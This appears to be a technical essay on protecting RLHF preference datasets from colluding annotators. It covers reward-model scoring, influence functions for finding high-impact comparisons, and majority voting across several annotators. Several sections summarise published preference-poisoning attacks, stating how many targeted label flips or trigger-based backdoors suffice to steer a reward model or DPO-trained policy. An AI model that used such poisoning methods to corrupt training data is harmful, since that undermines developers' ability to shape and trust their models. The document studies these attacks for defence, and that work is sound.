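# Sending high-influence preference comparisons to several annotators

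## Preference labels, selected comparisons and dishonest annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. Developers use it mostly on language models that have already learned to predict text, to teach them which answers people find helpful or harmless. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the simplest version into four steps. First, annotators, often paid contractors, rank different outputs. Second, if several annotators have ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their answers, for instance by majority rule. Third, the developer uses the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any output. Fourth, the developer trains the language model to produce outputs that score well.

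In practice, often only one person judges each comparison, and that person's answer goes into training unchecked. For most comparisons this hardly matters, because each answer is one of thousands. It matters more when an algorithm has picked the comparison because its answer will change the reward model a lot, and still more when a group of annotators has agreed to answer such comparisons falsely. A natural defence is to have several people judge the influential comparisons, so that honest annotators can outvote dishonest ones. This requires extra votes, and it fails if too many of the voters are dishonest.

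### From comparisons to scores

A comparison is one question put to an annotator: which of these two outputs is better? To turn the answers into scores, most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator picks A is the logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

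The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. The formula can also be used to estimate the gap from annotators' choices. If 73 of 100 annotators pick A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 1.

Training adjusts the reward model so that the formula gives high probabilities to the answers annotators gave. The loss for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, and the size of its slope with respect to the reward gap shows how strongly a single answer affects the model. Suppose the reward model currently scores A above B by 2. If an annotator picks A, the slope has size $1 - 0.88 = 0.12$, and training widens the gap. If the annotator picks B, the slope has size 0.88, about seven times as large, and training narrows the gap. A surprising answer therefore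 changes the model more than an expected one, whether the annotator has spotted a real flaw in A or is lying. Direct preference optimization, a popular variant of RLHF, skips the reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves, so false answers affect it too.

Honest people often disagree about comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that preference data are not ground truth in the way that labels in a mathematical dataset are. Annotators judge under instructions and time pressure, and one of them may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful. The Bradley–Terry formula can represent such disagreement, with an even split among annotators producing a small gap in scores. But if there is no ground truth, "false answer" needs a definition. The workable definition takes the right answer to be whatever a majority of honest annotators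 would say. Honest accuracy, written $p$, is the probability that a given honest annotator says it.

### Choosing which comparisons to ask about

Answers from people are slow and expensive, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the observation that some pairs of responses are more important than others. Active selection means letting an algorithm choose the pairs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version from Google DeepMind. For each prompt, the language model writes 16 responses, which makes 120 possible pairs. The reward model has 100 small networks attached, each trained on the same answers from a different random start, and each estimates the probability that one response beats the other. The algorithm sends out the pair on which those 100 probabilities vary most. For a prompt asking whether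 a comment was positive or negative, the probabilities varied least for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", where a vote would give the model almost no information. They varied most for "positive" against "Neutral".

The method matched conventional RLHF on 200,000 answers while using fewer than 20,000. Selecting comparisons accounts for only part of this gain, because the method also updates both models continuously as answers come in, which helps a good deal by itself. A larger reward model replaced human annotators, with answers sampled from Bradley–Terry probabilities, so the experiment included random noise but no dishonest answers.

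Selecting comparisons reduces the number of answers needed, but it makes each false answer more harmful if some annotators lie. When a tenth of the answers produce the same model, each answer has, on average, ten times the influence. A hundred false answers are 0.05% of a dataset of 200,000 but 0.5% of one of 20,000. Selection also directs annotators to questions that the existing data leave open, where there are few other answers to contradict a false one.

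### How many people judge each comparison

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, an early and influential language model trained with RLHF. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI usually had only one contractor label each comparison, to save money. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons, so one dishonest ranking could add up to 36 false labels to the data.

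There is a reasonable argument for asking only one annotator per comparison, because a second vote on an old comparison costs as much as a first vote on a new one, and the new one may teach the model more. Anthropic's researchers made a similar argument in 2022, in a passage that Coyne quotes. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good a use of money as a smaller, more carefully validated dataset. That seems a fair bet when errors are random, but it is a much worse one when annotators collude, because further comparisons from the same pool of annotators will contain false answers at the same rate as before.

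Some public datasets collect several votes per comparison. MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four judgments each, two from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, drawn from a pool of 227 annotators. *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses MultiPref to train reward models, randomly discards three of the four judgments "to simulate typical RLHF data collection", which suggests that researchers still regard one judgment per comparison as normal. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needs several votes per comparison, so it had to drop most of the comparisons in one of its four datasets because they had only one labeller.

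The chip company NVIDIA used more annotators per comparison for its HelpSteer3-Preference dataset. It required three to five independent annotators for every comparison, as it had for HelpSteer2-Preference, and then filtered out outlying votes (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*). The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons, labeled by more than 6,400 annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better, by more than a slight preference, on 24% of the pairs in the earlier HelpSteer2 data. With only one vote per pair, the label on these pairs would depend on which annotator received them.

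Collecting several votes per comparison is of limited use for detecting collusion unless the data also record who cast each vote. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, report that public preference datasets typically lack annotator identifiers alongside multiple labels. MultiPref is an exception, since *ResponseRank* could group its answers by annotator.

Much less is public about commercial practice. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The average score for the acquisition of training data was 31%, with OpenAI at 8%, Anthropic at 25%, and Google and Meta at 33% each. The indicators cover where new human-made data comes from, what instructions the workers receive, and how and where they work. None covers the number of annotators per comparison, so a company could score full marks, as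 IBM did, without disclosing it. The passage on crowd workers in the system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, confirms that the company hires people through data work platforms for "preference selection" and discusses their pay and working conditions, but does not give the number of votes per comparison. Coyne found that when technical reports justify their annotation choices at all, the reasons are often partial or implicit. This evidence does not show whether a leading developer in 2026 collects one vote or five on an important comparison.

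### Annotators who lie on purpose

In this threat model, a developer draws on a fixed pool of annotators. A share $a$ of them, the colluders, have agreed to give the wrong answer on certain comparisons. They answer all other comparisons as honest annotators would, so their records look ordinary. The developer assigns comparisons to annotators at random, so colluders cannot choose which ones they receive.

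Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat malicious annotators as a real concern and give the example of a content-moderation system that learns to let hate speech through because some annotators marked it as acceptable. However, their experiments use simulated noise and random flips, not a group of annotators acting together. The nearest real incident involved misuse of model access. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in 2026 to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. Anthropic also conceded that its risk report of that February "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The incident is evidence that some annotators break rules and that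 a major developer had overlooked the platforms they work on, but it isn't evidence of false labels.

Bukharin and colleagues also offer a remedy that needs no extra votes. They add a correction term to the Bradley–Terry formula for each comparison, making the probability of the recorded answer $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} + \delta_i)$, and fit the scores and corrections together, with a penalty that keeps most of the $\delta_i$ at zero. A label that strongly disagrees with the rest of the data gets a large correction and has much less effect on the scores. They prove that the method recovers the true scores if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. That condition fails if colluders make up a fixed share of the annotators and lie on a fixed share of the comparisons they see. The proof also bounds only the average squared error over all the training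 comparisons, which barely changes when a small cluster of scores is badly wrong, as colluders would aim for.

The case for extra votes also assumes that annotators are assigned at random from a fixed pool. Random assignment matters most, because it means each vote comes from a colluder with probability $a$, whichever comparison it is. If annotators could choose their tasks, a few colluders could all choose the same comparison and form the majority there. The fixed pool keeps $a$ constant. If colluders can open new accounts whenever the developer looks for more voters, asking for more votes may only bring in more colluders.

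In this calculation, $a$ must be the dishonest annotators' share of the votes, which can differ a lot from their share of the people unless everyone has the same workload. *WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser, had 56 contractors, and the top five supplied around half of the data. If those five had been colluding, a headcount would have put $a$ at 9% when the correct value was about 50%.

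Calculations with votes also need a value for $p$. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Two honest annotators agree when both give the majority answer or both miss it, so if every comparison were equally hard, $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.726$ and $p$ would be about 0.84. Comparisons differ in difficulty, which makes the true average somewhat lower, and on a near-tie $p$ is barely above one half. The usual worry about such calculations is that honest people make the same mistakes, for example because they all like long answers. Here the majority answer is right by definition, so a bias that most honest annotators share counts as right, and no number of votes from the same pool will correct it.

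A plain majority vote does not need the assumption that colluders behave well elsewhere, because it uses only the votes on the comparison at hand. The assumption matters for methods that give more weight to annotators with good records, since colluders can answer easy questions honestly to gain credibility for later lies. Chhan and colleagues, who use one such method, assume that at least 51% of the crowd shares an understanding of what good behaviour is. They also use the word "cartel" for any minority that consistently wants something different, whereas in earlier work it meant a small group steering the result away from the truth. The two kinds of group can look identical from their votes alone, so a defence that suppresses colluders may also suppress sincere dissenters.

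### Ten thousand comparisons and twenty colluders

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons, close to the size of MultiPref, and an algorithm has flagged 1,000 of them as highly influential. The pool has 200 annotators with equal workloads, and 20 of them collude, so $a = 0.1$. This assumed value keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate of how common collusion is.

With one vote per comparison, each annotator judges 50 comparisons, about five of them flagged. The colluders together receive about 100 flagged comparisons. If they recognise every one and answer it falsely, the dataset will contain about 100 deliberately false labels, which is 1% of all its labels and 10% of the most influential ones. This is the worst case, because real colluders would probably have only the text to go by and would miss some.

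Each colluder has lied five times in 50 answers. An honest annotator with $p = 0.84$ disagrees with the majority about eight times in 50, and a colluder, who also makes ordinary mistakes, about twelve times. Chance alone moves an honest annotator's count by two or three in either direction, so the difference would be weak evidence at best. If each comparison gets only one vote, nobody can compute the difference, because there is no majority.

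Honest annotators answer the other 900 flagged comparisons and, at the same accuracy, get roughly 144 wrong, compared with the colluders' 100. The colluders can aim all their wrong answers at one goal, while the honest errors fall on whichever subjects are hard, and many of them pull the reward model in opposite directions.

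## What makes a comparison influential

The example assumed that an algorithm had already flagged the 1,000 comparisons that matter most. Several formulas can produce such a list, but they select different comparisons. Most come from active learning, the study of which data points are worth labelling, and estimate how much a model would learn from an answer. Defending against colluders requires a slightly different estimate, of how much damage a false answer would do.

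### Four measures

Let $d = r_A - r_B$ be the difference between a reward model's scores for outputs A and B, and let $q = \sigma(d)$ be the model's predicted probability that an annotator picks A.

Predictive entropy measures how close that probability is to a coin toss:

$$\text{entropy} = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The entropy of the model's prediction is 1 bit at $q = 0.5$ and 0.47 bits at $q = 0.9$. In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025) use entropy to choose questions for a group of trainers. They trace the idea of asking about the least confident predictions to Lewis and Gale in 1994. Entropy depends only on $q$, so it gives the same value to a pair the model has too little data on and to a near-tie where the model has plenty of data and has correctly learned that honest people disagree.

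Disagreement within an ensemble does separate these cases. If $M$ reward models give the probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_M$, with mean $\bar q$, the disagreement is their variance:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(q_m - \bar q)^2$$

On a near-tie that the data already cover well, every model predicts about 0.5, so the variance between models is close to zero. The Google DeepMind method described earlier chooses pairs by this variance, and Chhan and colleagues use a similar rule.

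Expected model change, in the description by Erskine and colleagues, means "querying points likely to cause the greatest update to the model". A common version takes the length of the training gradient for each possible answer and averages the two, weighting each by its predicted probability. Let $g = \nabla_\theta d$ be the gradient of the score gap with respect to the model's parameters $\theta$. Under the Bradley–Terry loss the gradient is $-(1-q)g$ if A wins and $qg$ if B wins, so

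$$\text{expected change} = q(1-q)\lVert g\rVert + (1-q)q\lVert g\rVert = 2q(1-q)\lVert g\rVert$$

The weighting makes sense if annotators answer roughly as the model predicts. But colluders choose their answer, and they gain most from the one to which the model gives a low probability. This average gives that answer less weight.

Flip influence drops the weighting. It is the change in some quantity $f$ when one label is reversed and the model retrained:

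$$\text{flip influence} = f(\theta_{\text{flip}}) - f(\theta^*)$$

Here $\theta^*$ are the parameters trained on the original labels and $\theta_{\text{flip}}$ are those trained with one label reversed. The developer has to choose $f$, which could be the average loss on a set of trusted comparisons or the score of one output that an attacker might want to promote. The other three measures don't require this choice, so they are easier to use but cannot distinguish a harmless change from a dangerous one.

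### Deriving flip influence

Computing exact flip influence would require retraining the model once for every comparison. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted to neural networks in 2017, replace the retraining with a calculation on the trained model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applies them to reward models.

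Training finds the $\theta^*$ that minimises the average loss $L$ over $n$ comparisons. Suppose comparison $i$, with loss $\ell_i$, gets a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that training minimises $L + \varepsilon\ell_i$ instead. At the new minimum $\theta(\varepsilon)$ the gradient is zero:

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives

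$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i(\theta^*)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $L$. Where many comparisons pin the parameters down, the loss curves steeply, and multiplying by $H^{-1}$ makes the shift small. Where the data say little, the shift is large.

Reversing a label means taking away $\ell_i$ at its weight of $1/n$ and adding the loss for the opposite answer at the same weight. If the annotator picked A, the loss was $-\log\sigma(d)$ and becomes $-\log\sigma(-d)$. The difference is

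$$-\log\sigma(-d) + \log\sigma(d) = \log\frac{\sigma(d)}{\sigma(-d)} = \log e^{d} = d$$

The loss changes by exactly the score gap, so its gradient changes by exactly $g$, whatever the predicted probability. The slopes given earlier for a gap of 2, 0.12 and 0.88, point in opposite directions and so are 1 apart. With equal scores they are 0.5 and 0.5, again 1 apart. Substituting $g$ into the formula gives

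$$f(\theta_{\text{flip}}) - f(\theta^*) \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}g$$

If the annotator had picked B, only the sign would change. The right-hand side depends on the two outputs, the current model and the rest of the data, but not on the answer to this comparison. Before anyone has answered, a developer can therefore estimate how far apart the two possible answers would push the model and decide how many people to ask.

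*RLHFPoison* (2023), an early attack on reward models, scores each candidate flip by how much it changes the loss, which equals the size of the score gap. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the gradient version of this identity for direct preference optimization (DPO) with log-linear policies and extend it to linear reward models. In these models $g$ is a fixed vector, but in a deep network it changes as the parameters change, so the estimate holds only near the current model.

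Most published studies measure the effect of deleting a comparison, which can produce a very different ranking from measuring the effect of reversing its answer. Deleting an answer to which the model gave probability 0.88 changes the gradient by only $0.12g$, while reversing it changes the gradient by $g$, about eight times as much. The influence formula for DPO in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, contains the same factor, which shrinks as the model's probability for the answer rises. The two measures nearly agree when the model gave the answer a low probability. A ranking by deletion therefore understates what colluders could achieve by lying about comparisons whose honest answer is easy to predict.

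### Where the measures disagree

Suppose 400 comparisons are so alike that the reward model gives them all the same score gap, and honest annotators split 200 to 200. The best-fitting gap is 0. Reversing one label makes the split 199 to 201 and moves the gap by 0.01. Now suppose an unusual kind of pair occurs in only ten comparisons, and annotators picked A in nine of them. The best-fitting gap is $\ln 9$, or 2.2, and the model gives A a high probability, $q = 0.9$. Reversing one of the nine labels makes the split 8 to 2 and lowers the gap by 0.81 to $\ln 4$, or 1.4, which is about eighty times the change in the large group.

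| Measure | 400 near-copies, split 200–200 | Ten unusual pairs, split 9–1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy (bits) | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Expected model change | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| Flip influence on the gap, estimated | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| Flip influence on the gap, exact | 0.01 | 0.81 |

The table assumes $\lVert g\rVert = 1$ and an ensemble whose variance equals the sampling variance, $q(1-q)/m$ for a group of $m$ comparisons. The estimated flip influence is then $1/(mq(1-q))$. Entropy and expected model change both rank the near-tie first, which is the wrong order for this defence.

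Ensemble disagreement ranks the comparisons correctly and is closely related to flip influence. If the ensemble's variance is taken over score gaps instead of probabilities, the formula becomes $1/(mq(1-q))$, which is the same as the estimated flip influence of a comparison on its own gap. Real ensembles match this only roughly, because networks trained on the same answers can all extrapolate the same way to an unusual pair. They then agree with one another even though a single flipped answer would shift all their predictions.

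For the small group, a first-order estimate is 37% too high. If the one dissenting label were reversed instead, the vote would be ten to none and the best-fitting gap would be infinite, unless the training procedure penalises large scores. The approximation is worst for rare pairs with lopsided answers, which are among the comparisons that are most important for the defence to find.

Some comparisons matter only together with others. In the group of 400, each label has almost no influence, so none would appear on a list of the most influential comparisons. But if 20 colluders in a pool of 200 voted for B whenever they met one of the 400, the split would become about 180 to 220 and the gap would move by 0.2. Reversing 100 labels would move it by 1.1, more than reversing one label in the unusual group would. Adding up the individual influences predicts 1.0, so the formula works well for this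 group, but ranking comparisons one at a time would miss it.

Yang and colleagues treat an attack as this kind of sum. Each flip contributes a fixed vector, and the attacker looks for a set of flips whose vectors add up to the desired change. If one comparison contributes $(1, 5)$ and another $(1, -5)$, either flip alone moves the model mostly in the second direction, but together they move it only in the first. An attacker who wants to change only one behaviour therefore needs both. Their bounds also show why near-copies are dangerous. If each flip contributes a vector of length 1, 100 flips in unrelated directions can move the gradient by at most 10, but 100 flips in the same direction can move it by 100.

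### What influence functions find in preference data

Min and colleagues tested whether influence finds bad labels better than uncertainty does. They took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset and reversed some labels to imitate annotators who favour long answers (6.6% of labels) or flattering ones (4.2%). Then they trained reward models based on Llama-3-8B and ranked every comparison by its estimated effect on a small set of clean examples. The chance that a reversed label ranked above an untouched one was 80% for length and 71% for flattery. It was about 60% for entropy and the other scores based on the model's uncertainty or on distance from the clean examples.

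In the original dataset, with no labels reversed, reviewers judged 47 of the 100 comparisons with the most harmful estimated influence to be mislabelled, against 13 of 100 random comparisons. This is good evidence that influence can be used to find labels that are already wrong. It is weaker evidence that influence can be used to find comparisons where a future lie by an annotator would do damage, since many of those are currently labelled correctly.

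Removing harmful labels has produced smaller gains. In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025), Fein and Aranguiz-Dias deleted the worst-ranked 10% of about 8,500 comparisons of summaries and retrained a one-billion-parameter reward model. Accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test comparisons. Zhang and colleagues divided 5,000 comparisons into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. The middle third worked best. Training on the third that looked most helpful eventually led to overfitting, which they attribute to the validation set imperfectly reflecting what people prefer. A high influence score is therefore a poor guide to which data to keep, but developers can still use it to find comparisons where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

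None of these studies measures how few labels can change a result. The clearest figures come from leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, used an influence approximation to find the votes that mattered most, then deleted them and refitted the scores to check. On Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can vote between two models' answers, deleting 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. Both were surprising votes, in which the leading contender had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, changing the top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%, which is nearly 800 times the share deleted on Chatbot Arena.

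The Chatbot Arena result depends on two versions of GPT-4 having almost equal scores, so a very small change was enough to swap their ranks. A reward model has no top rank that could change, and what it learns is spread over millions of parameters. The range matters more than either figure because it shows that how concentrated influence is depends heavily on the dataset and on the quantity $f$ in question.

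### Targeted flips against random flips

Methods designed for noisy labels may not protect against deliberately false ones. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) notes that earlier robust methods for fixed preference datasets dealt with random noise or distribution shift, and proposes a method for handling a limited number of adversarial flips.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) compare the two kinds of flip most directly, in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*. They trained three language models of about seven billion parameters with DPO on 42,537 comparisons about harmlessness. In one condition, they reversed labels at random. In another, they trained a model on the unaltered labels, then reversed those on which it showed the largest implicit score gap in favour of the chosen answer. On Mistral 7B, reversing 25% of the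 labels this way did about as much harm as reversing 50% at random.

The same work has a better-known finding that 0.5% of the data is enough, but that figure applies to backdoor attacks, in which the attacker also adds a trigger phrase to the prompts. Annotators who can only vote cannot add one.

The selected comparisons were the ones the clean model was most confident about, so a ranking by entropy would have put them last. In a linear model, $d = \theta^{\top}g$, so a large score gap means that $g$ points strongly along the learned parameters, and a flip pushes directly against what the model has learned. This may be why flipping these comparisons was effective. But the advantage over random flips was only a factor of two. When the goal is to make a model more harmful in general, influence seems to be spread across many comparisons, and no short list would contain the whole attack. Colluders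 with a tenth of the votes also could not reverse a quarter of the labels.

An attacker with a narrow goal needs to reverse far fewer labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to make a reward model based on LLaMA-7B prefer one target response, which a clean model had scored lowest. They reversed comparisons in which the losing response resembled the target. The attack succeeded completely when they reversed 0.3% of the labels, or roughly 90 of about 30,000, and accuracy on ordinary test comparisons hardly fell. They then used poisoned reward models to train a language model. With 1% of labels reversed, the language model chose a randomly selected target response 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% without the attack.

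The language-model experiment was a single run, and the attack worked less well on two simulated robot tasks, where reversing 10% of labels gave a success rate just above 50%. Wu and colleagues attribute the language-model result to the many nearly identical responses in the dataset, which give an attacker a large cluster of labels to reverse together. Because the influence here is joint, a defence that ranks comparisons one at a time could overlook the most effective attack in these experiments.

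Yang and colleagues also tested their method on real preference data from Reddit. In one test they reversed seven of 50 labels, and the trained policy ended up 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the attacker's target. However, they built the target from seven known flips, so they knew in advance that a successful attack existed.

In all these experiments the attacker could reverse any label in the dataset, but colluders who receive comparisons at random can reverse only the labels on those comparisons. If they cast a tenth of the votes and each comparison gets one vote, they would need about 900 suitable comparisons in the dataset to make 90 targeted flips.

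### Errors in the estimates

The derivation assumes that training reached a true minimum of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that neural networks usually violate both assumptions. Exact retraining is also an imperfect standard, because runs with different random seeds differ even on identical data, and that difference can be larger than the effect of one label among thousands. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) address this in *f-INE* by treating influence as a hypothesis test that accounts for training randomness. They report that the method reliably finds poisoned examples in instruction data for Llama-3.1-8B.

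Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence estimates on data whose role they had controlled. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that teach a particular grammatical pattern, then checked whether those sentences were among the ten highest-scoring examples. In the model trained on the most text, those sentences made up as much as 86% of the top ten for one pattern but at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", even though a simple keyword search found the reflexive sentences perfectly. Estimates for models trained on less text did better on reflexives. Many of the other high-scoring sentences were related to the pattern, so the estimates were far from random.

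*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) describes a similar check that required training 270 models of 67 million parameters. It cautions that the scores may not predict the size of the effect of retraining, and that they may miss groups of examples whose effect appears only when the whole group is removed. Both studies concern ordinary text rather than preferences. A correct ranking is enough to choose which comparisons get extra votes, but allocating votes in proportion to influence would also require accurate effect sizes.

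Nobody can run this kind of check on a large reward model because it would take too many retrainings. Min and colleagues note that the worst-case error of their approximation grows with the square of the number of parameters in each layer, though the actual error may be much smaller. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias compared two estimators on the same data, one using the Hessian and one ignoring it. The estimators' lists of the most harmful comparisons largely overlapped, but their lists of the most helpful ones overlapped little more than they would by chance. This is a problem for the defence because colluders have good reason to reverse the label on a helpful, correctly labelled comparison.

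The choice of $f$ can cause a larger error than the mathematics used to estimate influence. When Min and colleagues replaced their clean examples with ones from a different dataset, the chance of ranking a bad label above a good one fell from 80% to 62%. A developer who measures influence on general helpfulness may give a low rank to the comparisons that determine how a model answers questions about a particular company or medicine.

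An influential comparison that the estimate misses still gets only one vote. If $N$ comparisons are influential and the estimate finds a share $s$ of them, colluders who hold a share $a$ of the votes can still falsify about $a(1-s)N$ labels. With $N = 1{,}000$, $a = 0.1$ and $s = 0.7$, that is 30 false labels, compared with 100 without extra votes, even if voting works perfectly on every comparison it covers. The colluders do not need to know which comparisons the developer missed, because they can lie on every comparison that looks useful to them.

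Pathmanathan and colleagues found that the most influential comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for Mistral or Gemma, which shared only 22% of their top 0.5% with each other. An outsider who uses a public model to predict a developer's most influential comparisons may therefore pick the wrong targets. The finding also creates a difficulty for the developer, because preference datasets are often reused for later models. A comparison that had little influence on one model, and so was labeled by only one annotator, may have a great deal of influence on the next.

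## What a majority vote gains from more annotators, with and without colluders

Once a developer has a list of influential comparisons, the defence is to send each one to several annotators and train on the majority answer. The argument for this comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority becomes more likely to be right as more voters join, and that its chance of being right approaches certainty. His proof assumes that voters' judgments are independent of one another and that every voter has the same probability, above one half, of being right (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

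For preference data with colluders in the pool, the argument needs two further conditions. First, the question must have a right answer, which is easier to assume for a criminal trial than for a choice between two chatbot responses. Second, colluders must be a minority of the annotators who vote on the comparison, which can fail even if they are a small share of the workforce.

### Honest disagreement

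The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that judgments of taste may have no correct answer, because they may only express what a person wants. Many comparisons are at least partly matters of taste. *Diverging Preferences* found that annotators in the MultiPref dataset disagreed about which response was better on about 39% of comparisons, leaving out those where nobody had more than a slight preference. On 11% of all comparisons, at least one annotator significantly preferred one response and at least one significantly preferred the other.

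We can't tell from a disagreement rate alone whether annotators have different tastes or are careless. Suppose four annotators each give the majority answer with probability 0.84 on every comparison, as the InstructGPT agreement rate implied. Mistakes alone would then prevent a unanimous vote on half of all comparisons. The 39% in MultiPref is not obviously more than noise would produce, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because MultiPref also let annotators declare a tie.

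Better evidence comes from reading the comparisons annotators disagreed on. *Diverging Preferences* sorted samples of them by cause. Different tastes in length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while errors in the responses played a part in only 14% and 24%. These percentages are rough, because one disagreement could have several causes and independent classifications of the same examples agreed only moderately. Still, taste and vague prompts together account for far more of the disagreement than mistakes do.

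Hiring experts doesn't necessarily help. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traced experts' disagreements about the safety of AI responses on mental health to their different professional frameworks. Working more carefully would not resolve such disagreements.

People are also inconsistent with themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looked at pairs of similar prompts scored by the same annotator. In the PRISM dataset, the median annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of these pairs. In the PluriHarms dataset, the median annotator did so on roughly a third. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since the prompts were not identical. Extra votes will average out any differences that are due to chance, but not lasting differences in taste.

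The right answer to a comparison can be defined as what most honest annotators would say. A vote among five annotators is then a small opinion poll, and it is wrong when its result differs from that majority view. But the definition includes a value judgment about whose view should count. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work finding that majority voting can under-represent some sociodemographic groups. It also cites social-choice theorists who treat the method of combining preferences as a normative decision. Adding votes measures the majority view more reliably, but it doesn't address the objection that the minority view should also have influenced the model.

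### From one vote to five

Suppose $k$ annotators vote, with $k$ odd to avoid ties, and each is right with probability $p$ independently of the others. The majority is right if at most $(k-1)/2$ of the votes are wrong. Adding up the probabilities of every such outcome gives

$$M_k(p) = \sum_{i=0}^{(k-1)/2} \binom{k}{i}\, p^{\,k-i}(1-p)^i$$

where $i$ is the number of wrong votes. With three votes this is $p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$. If $p = 0.7$, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five votes it is right 83.7% of the time.

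*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) uses this formula to work out when repeated labelling is worth paying for. Returns diminish quickly. At $p = 0.7$, the second and third votes together add 8.4 percentage points, and the fourth and fifth add 5.3. At $p = 0.9$, more than three votes add little, because a majority of three is already right 97.2% of the time. At $p = 0.5$, extra votes don't change the majority's accuracy, and below that they reduce it.

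The formula assumes that annotators are equally good. Sheng and colleagues also consider three annotators of unequal ability. If the annotators' accuracies are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the majority is right 78.8% of the time, slightly less often than the best annotator alone. But to use only the best annotator, a developer has to know who that is, and colluders can manipulate records of past accuracy. Relying on one person also removes the protection against that person being dishonest.

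Majority voting has worked well on questions with a factual answer. *Social Turing Tests* (2012) asked crowdworkers and students to tell fake social-network profiles from real ones, then took the majority view of each profile. Error rates were considerably lower than for individual judgments, and even the groups that most often mistook real profiles for fake ones did so for only one real profile in 50. According to the paper, the method requires people's errors to be uncorrelated.

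### Shared sources of error

That condition is hard to meet, because annotators who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes when they read the same text under the same instructions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) describe Condorcet's independence premise as "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups.

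Random assignment solves part of the problem. On any comparison, some share $p$ of honest annotators would give the majority answer. If the developer draws voters at random from a large pool, each honest voter gives that answer with probability $p$, independently of the others. A misleading but fluent response changes $p$ for that comparison but leaves the honest votes independent.

A standard philosophical objection to this move, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that once we fix enough of the circumstances to make votes independent, most voters will be wrong in some of those circumstances, such as a trial with a convincing liar in the witness box. The definition of the right answer formally blocks this objection but doesn't remove the harm. If a fluent falsehood fools 60% of honest annotators, a majority of five will endorse it 68% of the time. On factual questions,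 a developer would need an answer from outside the annotator pool to notice the error.

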